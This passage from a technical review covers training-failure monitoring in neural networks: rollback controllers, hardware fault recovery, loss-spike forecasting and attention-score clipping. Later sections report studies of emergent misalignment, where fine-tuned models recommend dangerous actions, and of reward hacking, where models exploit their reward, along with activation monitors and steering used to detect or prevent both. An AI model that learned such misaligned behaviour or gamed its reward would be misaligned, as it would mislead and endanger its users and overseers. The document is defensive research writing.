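The training loss comes from the batch that produced the update and carries that batch's noise, so Or prefers a probe set.

The snapshot always holds the most recently accepted state, so a rejection undoes exactly one update. In the example above, that wastes 10 seconds, or about $6. The snapshot requires enough memory for a second copy of that state. With AdamW at four bytes per number, the weights and the two running averages of a 70-billion-weight model take up 840 gigabytes. The controller also can't undo an update that looked acceptable when it arrived but did harm later. To deal with the wide spike at step 84,114, the K2 Team went back more than 2,000 steps.

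### What the tests show

To test the controller, Or trained a small image classifier and a small language model that predicts the next character of synthetic text, with each run lasting 250 steps. Starting at step 120, Or multiplied the gradients by 300 for ten steps. The tests used 20 random seeds, and for each seed the protected and unprotected runs had the same starting weights and batches. The probe loss of the unprotected runs jumped and came down slowly, with large differences between seeds. The protected runs had a lower peak and returned to normal sooner, and the controller rarely rejected updates outside the ten-step window.

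Or describes the disturbance as a deliberately severe stress test that does not represent the range of natural failures. It is easy to detect and lasts only ten steps, so a controller will succeed if it refuses updates until the disturbance ends. A natural spike may come from the state of the model, in which case the controller would keep restoring a state that is about to fail again, as happened with the K2-Horizon checkpoints.

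AdamW also complicates the comparison. It divides each step by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the gradients by 300 does not make the steps 300 times larger. With common settings, and gradients that would otherwise have stayed constant in size and direction, the steps grow to a little over twice their normal size by the end of the window. The average of squared gradients then stays inflated, so from about step 200 to the end of the run, each step is only about a sixtieth of its normal size.

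The unprotected run may therefore recover slowly partly because its weights can hardly change. This supports Or's decision to restore the optimizer state. It also suggests that gradient clipping, which the K2 Team uses routinely, would have prevented much of the damage by shrinking the gradients before they entered the optimizer's averages. However, Or does not compare the controller with clipping. The comparisons are with an unprotected run and with a rollback rule based on training loss, which reportedly acted late and gave frequent false alarms.

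The runs are also too short to measure rare mistakes. Twenty runs with 240 undisturbed steps each give 4,800 chances for a wrong rejection. Even if none had occurred, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,600 at 95% confidence, treating the steps as independent, which would mean 625 wrong rejections over a million steps. That rate would be tolerable here because each wrong rejection would lose only one update, but it would be unacceptable for a monitor that went back hundreds of steps each time.

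### What the guarantee covers

Or proves that, after every accepted update,

y(θₜ₊₁) ≤ ŷₜ + ε

The inequality follows directly from the acceptance rule, because the controller accepts a proposal only if y(θ′) − ŷₜ ≤ ε, and an accepted proposal becomes θₜ₊₁. The bound also holds after a rejection. When the controller accepts a set of weights, it moves the reference towards their probe loss, so that loss is no further above the new reference than it was above the old one. A later rejection changes neither the weights nor the reference.

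No single update can therefore raise the probe loss far above its recent average, whatever the optimizer does. The weakness is that the average itself can rise. Suppose that every accepted update lands exactly at the threshold, so that y(θₜ₊₁) = ŷₜ + ε. The reference then becomes

ŷₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)ŷₜ + α(ŷₜ + ε) = ŷₜ + αε

and rises by αε at every step. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, it rises by 0.01 per step, or by 10 in 1,000 steps, without one rejection. If the reference started at 2, the probe loss would end near 12.2. A language model that guesses uniformly among 250,000 possible tokens has a loss of about 12.4, so the controller would have approved almost every step from a working model to a useless one.

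Or's paper contains a bound on this long-run drift, but a very loose one. It allows the probe loss to rise by ε at every step, which comes to 200 over the same 1,000 steps. The calculation above gives a tighter limit. The reference can never rise by more than αε in one step, so

y(θₜ₊₁) ≤ y(θ₀) + ε + tαε

which permits a rise of about 10.2. Both limits keep growing for as long as the run continues.

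An optimizer that usually lowers the loss is unlikely to follow the threshold exactly, but a steady rise in the probe loss is a more ordinary failure that can also escape rejection. If the probe loss rises by r per step, the reference lags behind it by a gap that settles at r/α, and the controller rejects nothing as long as r/α is at most ε. With the same numbers, the controller accepts any steady rise of up to 0.01 per step, including a rise of 0.005, which adds a full point to the loss every 200 steps.

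The delay in the reference has the opposite effect when the loss is falling. If the loss falls by 0.02 per step, a normal proposal lies 0.4 below the reference, and the controller rejects an update only when it is 0.6 worse than expected. The controller is therefore least sensitive early in training, when the loss falls fastest. In the *K2-V2* run, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of the steps.

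A second test could limit the drift by rejecting any update whose probe loss exceeds the lowest reference so far by more than a fixed amount, such as 0.5. But a strict limit could also block intentional changes. If engineers switch to a new data mixture, for example, the model may get worse on the old probe examples while it improves at what they now want.

A tight threshold can effectively stop a run. Suppose the learning rate is slightly too high, and the probe losses of proposed updates from the current state average 0.1 above the reference, with a standard deviation of 0.02. A threshold of 0.2 accepts practically all of these updates. A threshold of 0.02 is four standard deviations below the average, so only about one in 32,000 passes. At 10 seconds per step, the next accepted update would take more than three and a half days on average.

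The algorithm can't end this wait, because the reference moves only after an acceptance and so can't adjust to the new situation. Because Or counts the learning-rate schedule as part of the optimizer state, each rejection also returns the schedule to its earlier position, and a rate that was due to fall would stay too high. On a chart, the probe loss would look flat and healthy. A practical version would need to count consecutive rejections and call an engineer when there are too many. Another team would have to find its own balance between drift and freezing, because Or doesn't report the values of ε and α used in the tests.

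### Recovery from hardware faults

Automatic correction has its strongest record with hardware failures, any one of which can halt a whole run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's experience with Llama 3, which trained on 16,384 processors for 54 days. Meta reported a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours, or roughly 470 in total. The team behind OPT handled its restarts by hand, but no engineering team would want to do that for so many failures.

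At that rate, the time between checkpoints becomes important. Let M be the average time between failures, c the time that training stops to save a checkpoint, and τ the interval between checkpoints. Leaving aside detection and restart, the share of time lost is about

c/τ + τ/(2M)

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the work repeated after failures. The sum is smallest when τ = √(2cM). If a save takes one minute and M is 167 minutes, the best interval is about 18 minutes, and the run still loses 11% of its time.

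ByteDance's ByteRobust reduces both terms. It saves a checkpoint at every step with less than 0.9% overhead, and keeps the backup copies on machines that are unlikely to fail together. It also keeps spare machines, already checked, ready to replace broken ones. In a three-month run on 9,600 processors, 97% of the elapsed time was productive. The remaining 3%, about 65 hours, would still cost $1.2 million at $2 per processor-hour.

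ByteRobust also has wide authority over machines. When it can't quickly find the exact cause of a failure, it removes a whole group of suspect machines, including healthy ones. This is reasonable because removing a healthy machine only wastes some capacity, whereas skipping a batch or going back to older weights changes the course of the model's training.

A hardware repair also has a clear goal, which is for the run to continue as though nothing had happened. Engineers can check this directly, whereas skipping batches allows no such check. After manually changing the training code, ByteDance's engineers sometimes rewind the run by a few steps and confirm that the loss repeats bit for bit.

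Frequent failures also make it easier to test a rule for correcting them. Over three months, Wan and colleagues recorded about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 training jobs. Most came with an error message or another clear sign, and the system typically detected these within about a minute and located the cause in 2 to 15 minutes. Errors in the processors' software made up 36% of all incidents, so a rule for handling them is tested thousands of times in three months, whereas a rule for wide loss spikes may be tested a few dozen times in a run.

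In reinforcement learning, some processors generate attempts while others update the model, so restarting everything after a failure can discard attempts that were nearly complete. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) describes a system that identifies which of these roles has failed, then restarts and reconnects it while preserving the attempts in progress. In a demanding test on a mathematics task with an 8-billion-weight model, 80% of the system's time was productive, and it outperformed ByteRobust by 20%.

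Recovering from a hardware fault is harder when the fault produces no error message. A processor may occasionally return a wrong number, and the corrupted gradient then enters the update that all the machines share. The symptom is a sudden divergence in the loss or a NaN, which bad data or a bug can also cause. In one such case, ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines. Of four NaN incidents in a month of its largest jobs, three came from infrastructure and one from users' code. A monitor that skipped the batch after every NaN would have left the three infrastructure faults in place.

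ByteDance's engineers still respond to loss spikes manually. Wan and colleagues list skipping problematic batches and tuning training settings among the reasons for manual restarts. These restarts account for 17% of all recorded incidents, a figure that also includes restarts for routine code improvements.

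## How far ahead training failures can be predicted

A warning before a failure could save the useful training that a rollback discards. The best-documented signs of a loss spike appear fewer than ten steps before it, and the best-tested alarm for a behavioural failure usually goes off at the same time as the failure. Researchers have also found earlier signs, but mostly by analysing runs that had already failed.

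### Measuring a forecast

If a monitor raises an alarm at step a and the failure begins at step b, the lead time is b − a. Sensitivity is the share of failures that come after an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that come before a failure. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy steps on which the monitor raises an alarm. These figures depend on the window after an alarm in which a failure counts as predicted. With no limit, an alarm at step 1 would count as predicting every failure in the run, so a test has to fix the window in advance.

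An alarm can precede a failure by chance. If a run fails at step 9,000 of 10,000, an alarm at a random step has a 90% chance of coming before the failure. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), a study of alarms on failures in text that language models write, therefore compares each method with random alarms that flag the same share of the text. The same comparison would suit training monitors.

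The lead time also has to be longer than the time it takes to respond. A program inside the training loop can act within one step. The K2 Team's loss monitor, which is read every 30 minutes, would nearly always miss a warning that came eight steps before a failure.

Finally, the threshold for an alarm should be chosen on different runs from those used to test it, because someone who chooses a threshold while looking at a set of spikes can usually find one that fits those spikes.

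### Why most alarms about a rare failure are wrong

Suppose that a run has one spike per 10,000 steps, and that a monitor catches 90% of spikes and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy steps. Over 10,000 steps it gives an average of 0.9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is right. In general, if π is the share of steps on which a spike begins, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate,

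precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The models in *K2-Horizon* had between 0.3 and 4 spike episodes per 10,000 steps on their final paths. The table shows the precision over that range at 90% sensitivity.

| Spikes per 10,000 steps | False alarms on 1% of steps | On 0.1% | On 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 2.6% | 21% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 26% | 78% |

In the first example, catching every spike would raise the precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Pausing the run for ten minutes at every alarm would add 1,000 minutes to every 10,000 steps, which otherwise take about 1,670 minutes.

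False alarms tend to come in bursts, so it is fairer to count each burst once. If the 100 false alarms came in 20 bursts, the precision would be about 4%. But many spikes are harmless, and it is harder to warn only of the harmful ones. The 3.7-billion-weight K2-Horizon model needed one rollback in 1.1 million steps, and a 1% false-alarm rate over those steps would produce 11,000 false alarms.

### The size of Adam's updates

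AdamW divides each gradient by the square root of v, its running average of squared gradients. The average follows the rule

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

With the common setting β₂ = 0.999, the newest squared gradient has a weight of only 0.001 in v. If a layer's gradients suddenly grow tenfold, their squares grow a hundredfold, but v rises by only about 10% in the first step. The optimizer then takes a much larger step than it would if v were up to date.

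Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, tested whether this mismatch predicts loss spikes. They measured

RMSₜ = √(average of gₜ² / vₜ)

over the weights of one layer. The value stays near 1 when v is up to date, and in the tenfold example it jumps to about 9.5. They trained two sizes of a model that matches images to captions, for 20,000 steps at a time and with several values of β₂. An alarm was any value of at least 2.3 in the patch embedding, the layer that turns small pieces of an image into lists of numbers.

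In the larger model, 14 of 15 loss spikes came 1 to 8 steps after an alarm, as did 13 of 15 in the smaller one. A loss spike would have fallen in that window by chance about 1% of the time or less. But when Wortsman and colleagues measured the same ratio in a middle layer of the larger model, none of the loss spikes followed an alarm. A monitor therefore has to measure the ratio in the right layer, which may be different in a language model.

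The larger model's runs produced 76 alarms, so the precision was about 18%. This is much better than in the first example above because false alarms were rarer. The windows after the 76 alarms cover 608 steps. If that was less than 1% of training, the runs had more than 60,000 steps in total, and at most about 0.1% of those steps had a false alarm. But these figures may overstate how well the method works, because Wortsman and colleagues set the thresholds by checking that they matched what looked like spikes, then counted the results on the same runs. They report no test on unseen runs.

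Predictions with 18% precision and a lead of a few steps are good enough if a false alarm does little harm. Wortsman and colleagues changed the optimizer so that it divides a layer's learning rate by RMSₜ whenever RMSₜ exceeds 1. A false alarm then only makes one layer's update smaller for one step. The change removed the spikes in the larger model and gave better accuracy than gradient clipping. Like clipping, it is part of the training recipe and doesn't require a monitor.

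### Curvature above the stability limit

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, explain how an out-of-date average turns into a spike. Their explanation uses curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Take a single weight θ with loss ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so a step of plain gradient descent gives

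θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ

The weight approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature λ must be below 2/η. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, the weight changes sign and shrinks by 10% at each step. At 21, it changes sign and grows by 10% at each step, so after 50 steps it is 117 times as large.

Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies, divides each step by √v, which has the same effect as dividing the curvature by √v. Momentum, the averaging of past gradients, divides it by a further 19 at the usual setting. In this example, stability therefore requires

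λ / (19√v) < 2/η

When training goes well, the gradients shrink and v shrinks with them. The left side then rises, even though the shape of the loss surface hasn't changed, and it can eventually cross the limit. When it does, the gradients start to grow. This should raise v and restore stability, but v responds slowly when β₂ is close to 1.

In a one-weight experiment with β₂ = 0.99, the curvature crossed the limit at step 782, but v kept falling until step 845. The loss spiked in the meantime. With β₂ = 0.5 and less momentum, v responded at once and the loss only oscillated. A spike therefore depends on the curvature staying above the limit, so a brief crossing may do no harm.

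A real network has a different curvature in each direction. Write g for the gradient and H for the matrix of curvatures. In plain gradient descent, the loss changes in one step by about

−η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

and it rises when gᵀHg/‖g‖², the curvature along the gradient, exceeds 2/η. Bai and colleagues use a version adjusted for Adam as their predictor. In a small network with seven spikes, the largest curvature in any direction exceeded the limit at ten steps, but spikes occurred only when the curvature along the gradient did so too.

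Curvature along the gradient is a more accurate signal than the largest curvature, but it gives less warning. In another small network, the largest curvature crossed the limit at step 179, and the curvature along the gradient crossed it at step 184, just as the spike began. A monitor that used the largest curvature would have had five steps' warning, but the largest curvature can also stay above the limit in a healthy run. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and found several curvatures 5% to 14% above the limit of 2/η. Training did not diverge, and the curvature along the actual step stayed at the limit.

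Batch noise makes exact prediction harder because a monitor in a real run has to estimate curvature from a limited number of examples. Suppose the true value is 5% below the limit and the noise has a standard deviation of 5% of the limit. The estimate will exceed the limit on about 16% of steps even though no spike is coming. Requiring three crossings in a row cuts this to 0.4% if the errors are independent, but it delays the warning by two steps when the lead time is only a few steps.

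Bai and colleagues handled the noise in a 10-million-weight transformer by taking the smallest of three values for each step, from the step before, the step itself and the step after. This signal matched all seven spikes in the run. However, assessing step t requires the value from step t + 1, so the signal confirms a spike more than it forecasts one. They also examined one representative spike in a model with 187 million weights. Neither result tests a fixed alarm on unseen runs.

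According to Bai and colleagues, the calculation becomes demanding well beyond 200 million weights. The largest K2-Horizon model has nearly 2,000 times that many. They also sort spikes into neutral, benign, malignant and catastrophic, and say that telling these apart precisely is still an open problem. Even a perfect forecast of a spike would therefore not be enough to decide whether a monitor should act.

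Some failures develop more slowly. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that diverge permanently after long, apparently healthy training. Quantization error, the error from storing numbers with few digits, grew rapidly in the output layer before these failures. Lower precision made the failures happen sooner, and higher precision made training more stable, which is evidence that the error helps to cause them. Because this cause builds up gradually, tracking it is a promising way to get a longer warning, but an engineer would first need to know how often the same error grows in runs that stay healthy.

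### The gradient norm in a large run

The gradient norm is the easiest of these signals to obtain, since most runs already record it. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the K2 Team estimated how the odds of a spike starting depend on the norm in the preceding steps, controlling for how recently the run had spiked or restarted and how often it had been spiking. For each standard deviation by which the log of the norm was higher in the ten steps before, the odds of a spike were multiplied by 1.9 in the first phase and 1.8 in the second. High values 11 to 100 steps before did not measurably raise the odds further.

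This is a weak alarm even within those ten steps. The normal rate is 4 spikes per 10,000 steps. A norm three standard deviations above average multiplies the odds of a spike by about 7, so the chance that one begins at the next step is about 1 in 370. *K2-Horizon* doesn't treat the rise as an independent warning, because it comes so late that it may be part of the spike. The estimates come from one run, and the similar result in the second phase is only a partial check.

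The gradient norm may do worse than the update-size ratio because it combines every layer. Suppose one layer has a gradient norm of 0.01 and the total is 0.5. If that layer's gradients grow tenfold, the total rises by only 2%, to 0.51, while the layer's update-size ratio jumps to about 9.5. The norm can also rise and fall with the loss without giving any warning. In *K2-V2*, spikes in the norm were more common in the first half of training, much like loss spikes, but an engineer can't use that overlap to predict which step the loss will spike at.

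### Looking for earlier signs

In *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier signs of failure by disturbing training runs. They trained both language models, with up to 774 million weights, and reinforcement-learning policies for simulated robots. Between 20% and 40% of the way through, they briefly raised the learning rate, added noise to the weights, corrupted the data or altered the reward. A separate network trained on undisturbed runs condensed the telemetry into a few numbers and tracked how far these moved from their normal course. In runs that later collapsed, the numbers drifted before performance fell, and the drift involved several measurements at once.

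However, Zhang, Yao and colleagues established this order in retrospect. They looked for drift in a fixed window before each known collapse, and they explicitly do not claim to predict failures. A live monitor can't use that window because the collapse hasn't happened yet. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs fail and all 10 drift first, but 50 of the 90 healthy runs also drift. A study of the failed runs would find drift before every collapse, but five out of six warnings from a live monitor would be false.

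The disturbances also make the task easier than in an ordinary run, because the drift may partly reflect the disturbance itself. A disturbance does not always lead to collapse. One brief jump in the learning rate permanently ruined training with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, while two other algorithms remained stable. An alarm that responded to the jump would have correctly predicted PPO's failure but raised false alarms for the other two.

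*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test, using 682 real training runs. The forecasters, which included 11 language models and 8 other methods, received the first 20% of each run's curve, along with its settings, description and code, and had to predict the rest. The score measures how much a forecast reduces the error from repeating the last value seen, where 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect forecast.

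At extending smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method 0.62. On noisy reward curves, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. But no method could reliably predict which runs would fail. Zhao and colleagues fixed the main test sets before they evaluated any model, so this result applies to unseen runs. The ability to extend a normal curve apparently helps little in predicting failure, perhaps because a failing run often looks like a healthy one early on.

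### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. It can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model learns broad bad behaviour from narrow data. For example, a model fine-tuned on code with security holes may recommend dangerous actions when asked unrelated questions. The training loss can look normal throughout, so researchers have searched the model's activations for signs of the problem.

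Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built a monitor that tracks seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Before fine-tuning, they ran the model with instructions to show each trait and with instructions to do the opposite. They used the difference between the average activations as the direction for that trait, much as in earlier work on persona vectors. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the activations had moved along each direction. A statistical model predicted the rate of misaligned answers from the seven distances, and the monitor raised an alarm when the predicted rate exceeded 6%.

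The monitor was fitted on four datasets and tested on three others, with four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights. The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 unseen runs. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised a false alarm on 2.0% of the safe ones.

Nearly half of the test checkpoints were dangerous, so about 98% of the alarms were right. If only 1 checkpoint in 100 were dangerous, about 33% of the alarms would be right at the same error rates. That may still be good enough if an alarm only triggers a fuller evaluation, as Nghiem and colleagues propose.

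The monitor did much worse on lead time. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it gave an alarm before the checkpoint where the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four, at that checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The median lead time was zero. The method therefore seldom predicts misalignment, but it can detect it with little compute because it avoids generating and judging answers at every checkpoint.

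It may also need recalibration for a new training recipe. The main tests used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. In tests that trained all the weights, the size of the drift levelled off within ten steps and no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed. Even under LoRA, a single measure of drift can mislead. Two runs of the same model had moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. Using all seven distances helped to distinguish such cases.

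*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no reproducible change in the activations that consistently predicted the onset of misalignment. The activations moved back and forth whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and the behaviour depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data. These results are a reason to doubt that an activation signal from one fine-tuning setup will give advance warning in another. They don't directly contradict Nghiem and colleagues, whose monitor estimates the current rate of bad answers and doesn't depend on a sudden transition beforehand.

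The point at which misalignment appears can vary widely between training runs, which makes it hard to forecast from timing alone. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) evaluated saved checkpoints from 40-step fine-tuning runs on insecure code. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the model had on average learned 93% of the coding task by the last safe checkpoint, so stopping there would have lost little. But the last safe step ranged from 8 to 36, and for one model it was step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with another. The paper identified these points after the runs had finished, so it doesn't show how a monitor could recognise such a point during a new run.

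### Early signs of reward hacking

*SimHack* (2026) attempts the longest forecast, made before a reinforcement-learning run begins. It defines the onset of reward hacking (t₅₀) as the first step at which at least half of the model's sampled attempts exploit the reward. The forecaster may learn from other runs but must finish its prediction before the target run starts.

*SimHack* found that how often a model cheats before training does not determine when hacking begins, because the rest of the training recipe also matters. As a simplified example, suppose each training step multiplies the odds of a hack by a constant factor. If the odds grow by 5% per step, a model that starts with hacks in 1% of attempts reaches 50% after about 94 steps. A model that starts at 0.1% but trains under a recipe with 10% growth reaches 50% sooner, after about 73 steps.

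In the same model, at 5% growth per step, hacking takes about 60 steps to rise from 5% of attempts to 50%. A monitor that recognises hacks in a sample of transcripts could raise an alarm at 5%, leaving the team time to repair the reward before most attempts are hacks. That alarm comes too late if the team counts the first hack as the failure. The alarm also depends on the monitor recognising the hack, which is hardest when the model has found an exploit that nobody expected.

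## Intervening before a failure, and knowing whether it helped

An alarm is useful only if the response is likely to save more time and compute than it uses. For numerical failures, a few responses that use very little of either already work. It is harder to show that a response prevented a failure, because nobody sees what would have happened without it.

### When acting on a forecast pays

Suppose a monitor has just raised an alarm. Let p be the probability that a failure follows, L the loss if it does and nobody acts, a the share of that loss that acting averts, and C the cost of acting, which the team pays whether or not a failure was coming. Doing nothing costs pL on average. Acting costs C + p(1 − a)L. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

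p × a × L > C

In the earlier example with one spike per 10,000 steps, about 0.9% of alarms were right. If a failure would lose 20 hours of training, and acting on the alarm would save half of that, the left side is 0.009 × 0.5 × 1,200 minutes, or about 5 minutes. Pausing for ten minutes at every alarm would lose more time than it saved, but a change that takes a few seconds could save time overall.

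L has to be the loss that remains after other safeguards have acted. With automatic rollback, a routine spike sets the example run back about 46 minutes instead of 20 hours. The limit on C then falls to about 12 seconds, roughly one training step. Even with the update-size alarm's 18% precision, the limit would be only about 4 minutes. If rollback works, an early response to loss spikes therefore has to lose almost no time.

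Reward hacking is different because rollback doesn't fix it. If a team would otherwise lose five days of training, the limit at 0.9% precision is about 32 minutes, which is long enough for a person to read some transcripts. C also includes any harm the response does to a healthy model, which may not appear for thousands of steps.

### Clipping attention scores

Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion weights from the company Moonshot AI, had a nearly free response built into its training. (It is unrelated to the K2 Team's models.) The response concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to one another. Each attention head multiplies the activations for every token by two weight matrices, Wq and Wk, to get a query q and a key k. The score between tokens i and j is

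sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is the number of entries in a query. The head turns these scores into weights by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1, so a token whose score is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. If Wq and Wk both double in size, the scores quadruple.

The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, found that scores often grew out of control under Muon, the optimizer it wanted to use. Its remedy, QK-Clip, takes the largest score S that each head produced on the current batch. If S exceeds a threshold τ, QK-Clip rescales that head's weights after the optimizer's update:

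γ = τ / S, Wq ← √γ Wq, Wk ← √γ Wk

For example, if S is 125 and τ is 100, then γ is 0.8. Each matrix shrinks by about 11%, and every score in the head shrinks by 20%, which brings the largest back to about 100. The result is not exactly 100 because the optimizer has changed the weights since the model computed S.

An earlier version of QK-Clip rescaled every head by the same factor. With one head at 1,000 and the rest at 50, it would have cut all the scores to a tenth. The Kimi Team saw that only a few heads had exploding scores, so it clipped each head separately. In Kimi K2's form of attention, the heads also share part of their keys. QK-Clip doesn't change that part and makes the whole correction on the query side, so it doesn't affect the other heads.

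Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with QK-Clip's threshold τ set to 100 and had no loss spikes. In the first 70,000 steps, QK-Clip acted at least once on 12.7% of the heads, or about 500 of 3,904. After that, the largest scores stayed below the threshold, so QK-Clip no longer acted.

QK-Clip is on the border between a training recipe and a monitor, since the Kimi Team combined it with the optimizer. But it works like a predictive intervention, because a high score matters only as a sign of later trouble. It changes weights directly, which is about the widest scope a monitor can have, but it can only shrink the query and key weights of a head whose largest score is too high, and only by about enough to bring that score back to the threshold. Tightly limiting the size of an intervention can make it fairly safe even when it changes weights.

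The evidence that QK-Clip prevented a failure in Kimi K2 is indirect. In a 53-billion-weight model without clipping, the scores soon passed 1,000, a level that the Kimi Team says usually brings instability. In a 3-billion-weight model, clipping at a threshold of 30 made almost no difference to the loss, which suggests that clipping does little harm but isn't evidence that it helps. *DriveZero* (2026), which describes a self-driving system, more directly compares a run clipped at a threshold of 1,000 with a run without clipping. The loss spiked only in the run without clipping.

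### A test with matched runs

Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, tested a similar intervention much more thoroughly on small language models that train normally for a while and then collapse because of rounding errors. Their monitor, QK-Guard, measures attention scores on four fixed sequences every 50 to 200 steps and averages each query's largest score within each layer. When the highest layer average passes 30, it permanently switches on QK normalisation, which rescales queries and keys to a standard size before the model compares them.

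In six matched pairs of runs on one version of the model, QK-Guard acted between steps 6,100 and 13,400. All six unguarded runs later collapsed, and none of the guarded ones did. If the guard had no effect and either run in a pair was equally likely to be the one that collapsed, the chance of this result would be 1 in 64. But with only six guarded runs, the true failure rate with the guard could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence.

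The warning also came early. In one replayed run, the scores crossed the threshold at least 1,500 steps before the collapse, while the loss was still healthy. An ordinary loss spike gives only a few steps of warning, and the difference is probably because rounding errors build up gradually. Xie and colleagues had fixed the threshold on the original model before launching the guarded runs on other versions, so they did not choose it to fit the results of those runs.

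They also compared different responses to the same alarm. Clipping the query and key weights rescued both runs tested, which finished with losses of about 3.7. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth did not prevent divergence, and the loss ended at 6.65. In other tests, rolling back, reshuffling the data and resetting the optimizer failed from both restore points, but both points came after the trouble had begun. A monitor can therefore raise an accurate alarm and still fail to save the run if the only response it is allowed to make is the wrong one.

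Nearly all of these runs contained a known fault, so nearly every alarm was bound to be right. QK-Guard also acted at least once in a run without the fault, and the tests don't show how often that would happen in ordinary training. A false alarm would probably do little damage, since guarded runs of the original model finished with a loss within 0.03 of that of runs that used normalisation from the start.

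### Acting on harmless or useful changes

A fixed threshold on attention scores can trigger corrections that aren't needed. *MUON-RT* (2026) examines fine-tuning in which a model learns from a teacher version of itself. The largest attention score stayed within 1% of its original value, so there was no growth to correct. A threshold of 100 would still have rescaled about 27 heads whose scores are high by design, because they direct much of their attention to a fixed token.

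Clipping harms the training method that *MUON-RT* proposes, which uses the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's. Multiplying a head's query weights by 0.9 creates a difference of 1.9% of the matrix's norm, while learning creates only 0.1% to 0.3%. The clip would therefore obscure what the student was learning. For its comparison runs with clipping, *MUON-RT* set each head's threshold 10% above its largest score in the first ten steps, which allows for heads whose scores start high.

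A warning sign can also stop predicting failure when the training recipe changes. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes a model that makes predictions from tables of data. In runs without QK normalisation, factors that multiply the attention scores grew, and then the gradient norm and the loss rose abruptly. With normalisation, similar factors kept growing but the loss stayed nearly constant. The paper suggests that this growth may benefit some heads by letting them concentrate on a few relevant rows. An alarm calibrated on runs without normalisation could therefore give many false warnings on runs with it.

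Some disturbances occur as a model gains a new ability. Barez and colleagues describe a study of small transformers that learned to continue repeated patterns, such as predicting "C" after "A B C A B". The ability appeared abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the training loss had a small bump during the same period. A monitor that rolled training back at every bump would return the model to a point before it had the ability. If the bump came back on each attempt, the monitor could keep the model from ever learning it.

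### Persona vectors

Behavioural failures have no measure as simple as an attention score, but persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are a partial substitute. Each is a direction in the activations for a trait such as malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor tracks similar directions.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, explain how to extract one. The model answers the same questions under an instruction to be evil and under an instruction to be helpful. A second model checks the answers, and the researchers keep only the questions on which both instructions worked. With N such questions, the vector is

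e = (1/N) Σ h₊(qᵢ) − (1/N) Σ h₋(qᵢ)

where h₊(qᵢ) is the model's average activation while it gives the evil answer to question i, and h₋(qᵢ) is the average for the helpful answer. Each layer has its own vector. Researchers use the one that changes behaviour most when they add it to the activations, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

A team can use the vector before fine-tuning begins. It runs each training example through the model and measures how far the activations h point along the vector:

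score = h · e / ‖e‖

According to Barez and colleagues, such scores can flag whole datasets and single examples that would induce the trait. The team can then remove the data before training starts. A false alarm removes one example, which matters only if the model would have learned something useful from it.

The vector can also limit the trait during training. In preventive steering, the training code adds a multiple of the vector to the activations at every step:

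h̃ = h + αe

Adding a malice vector during training can prevent the model from learning malice. If the training data push the model towards a trait that the vector already supplies, there is less pressure on the weights to change. The team then removes the vector after training.

As a simplified example, let w be the amount of the trait that comes from the weights and α the amount that steering adds, and suppose a total of 5 fits the data best. The loss is ½(w + α − 5)², so training moves w to 5 − α. Without steering, w ends at 5. With α = 5, it stays at 0, and the finished model doesn't have the trait. With α = 8, it goes to −3, which is an overcorrection. The right α depends on the total that best fits the data, which a team may not know in advance.

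### What preventive steering does to a model

Kaczér and colleagues tested preventive steering on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, then measured how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions from the same field as the training data.

| Training data | General questions, no steering | General questions, steering | Same field, no steering | Same field, steering |
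|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
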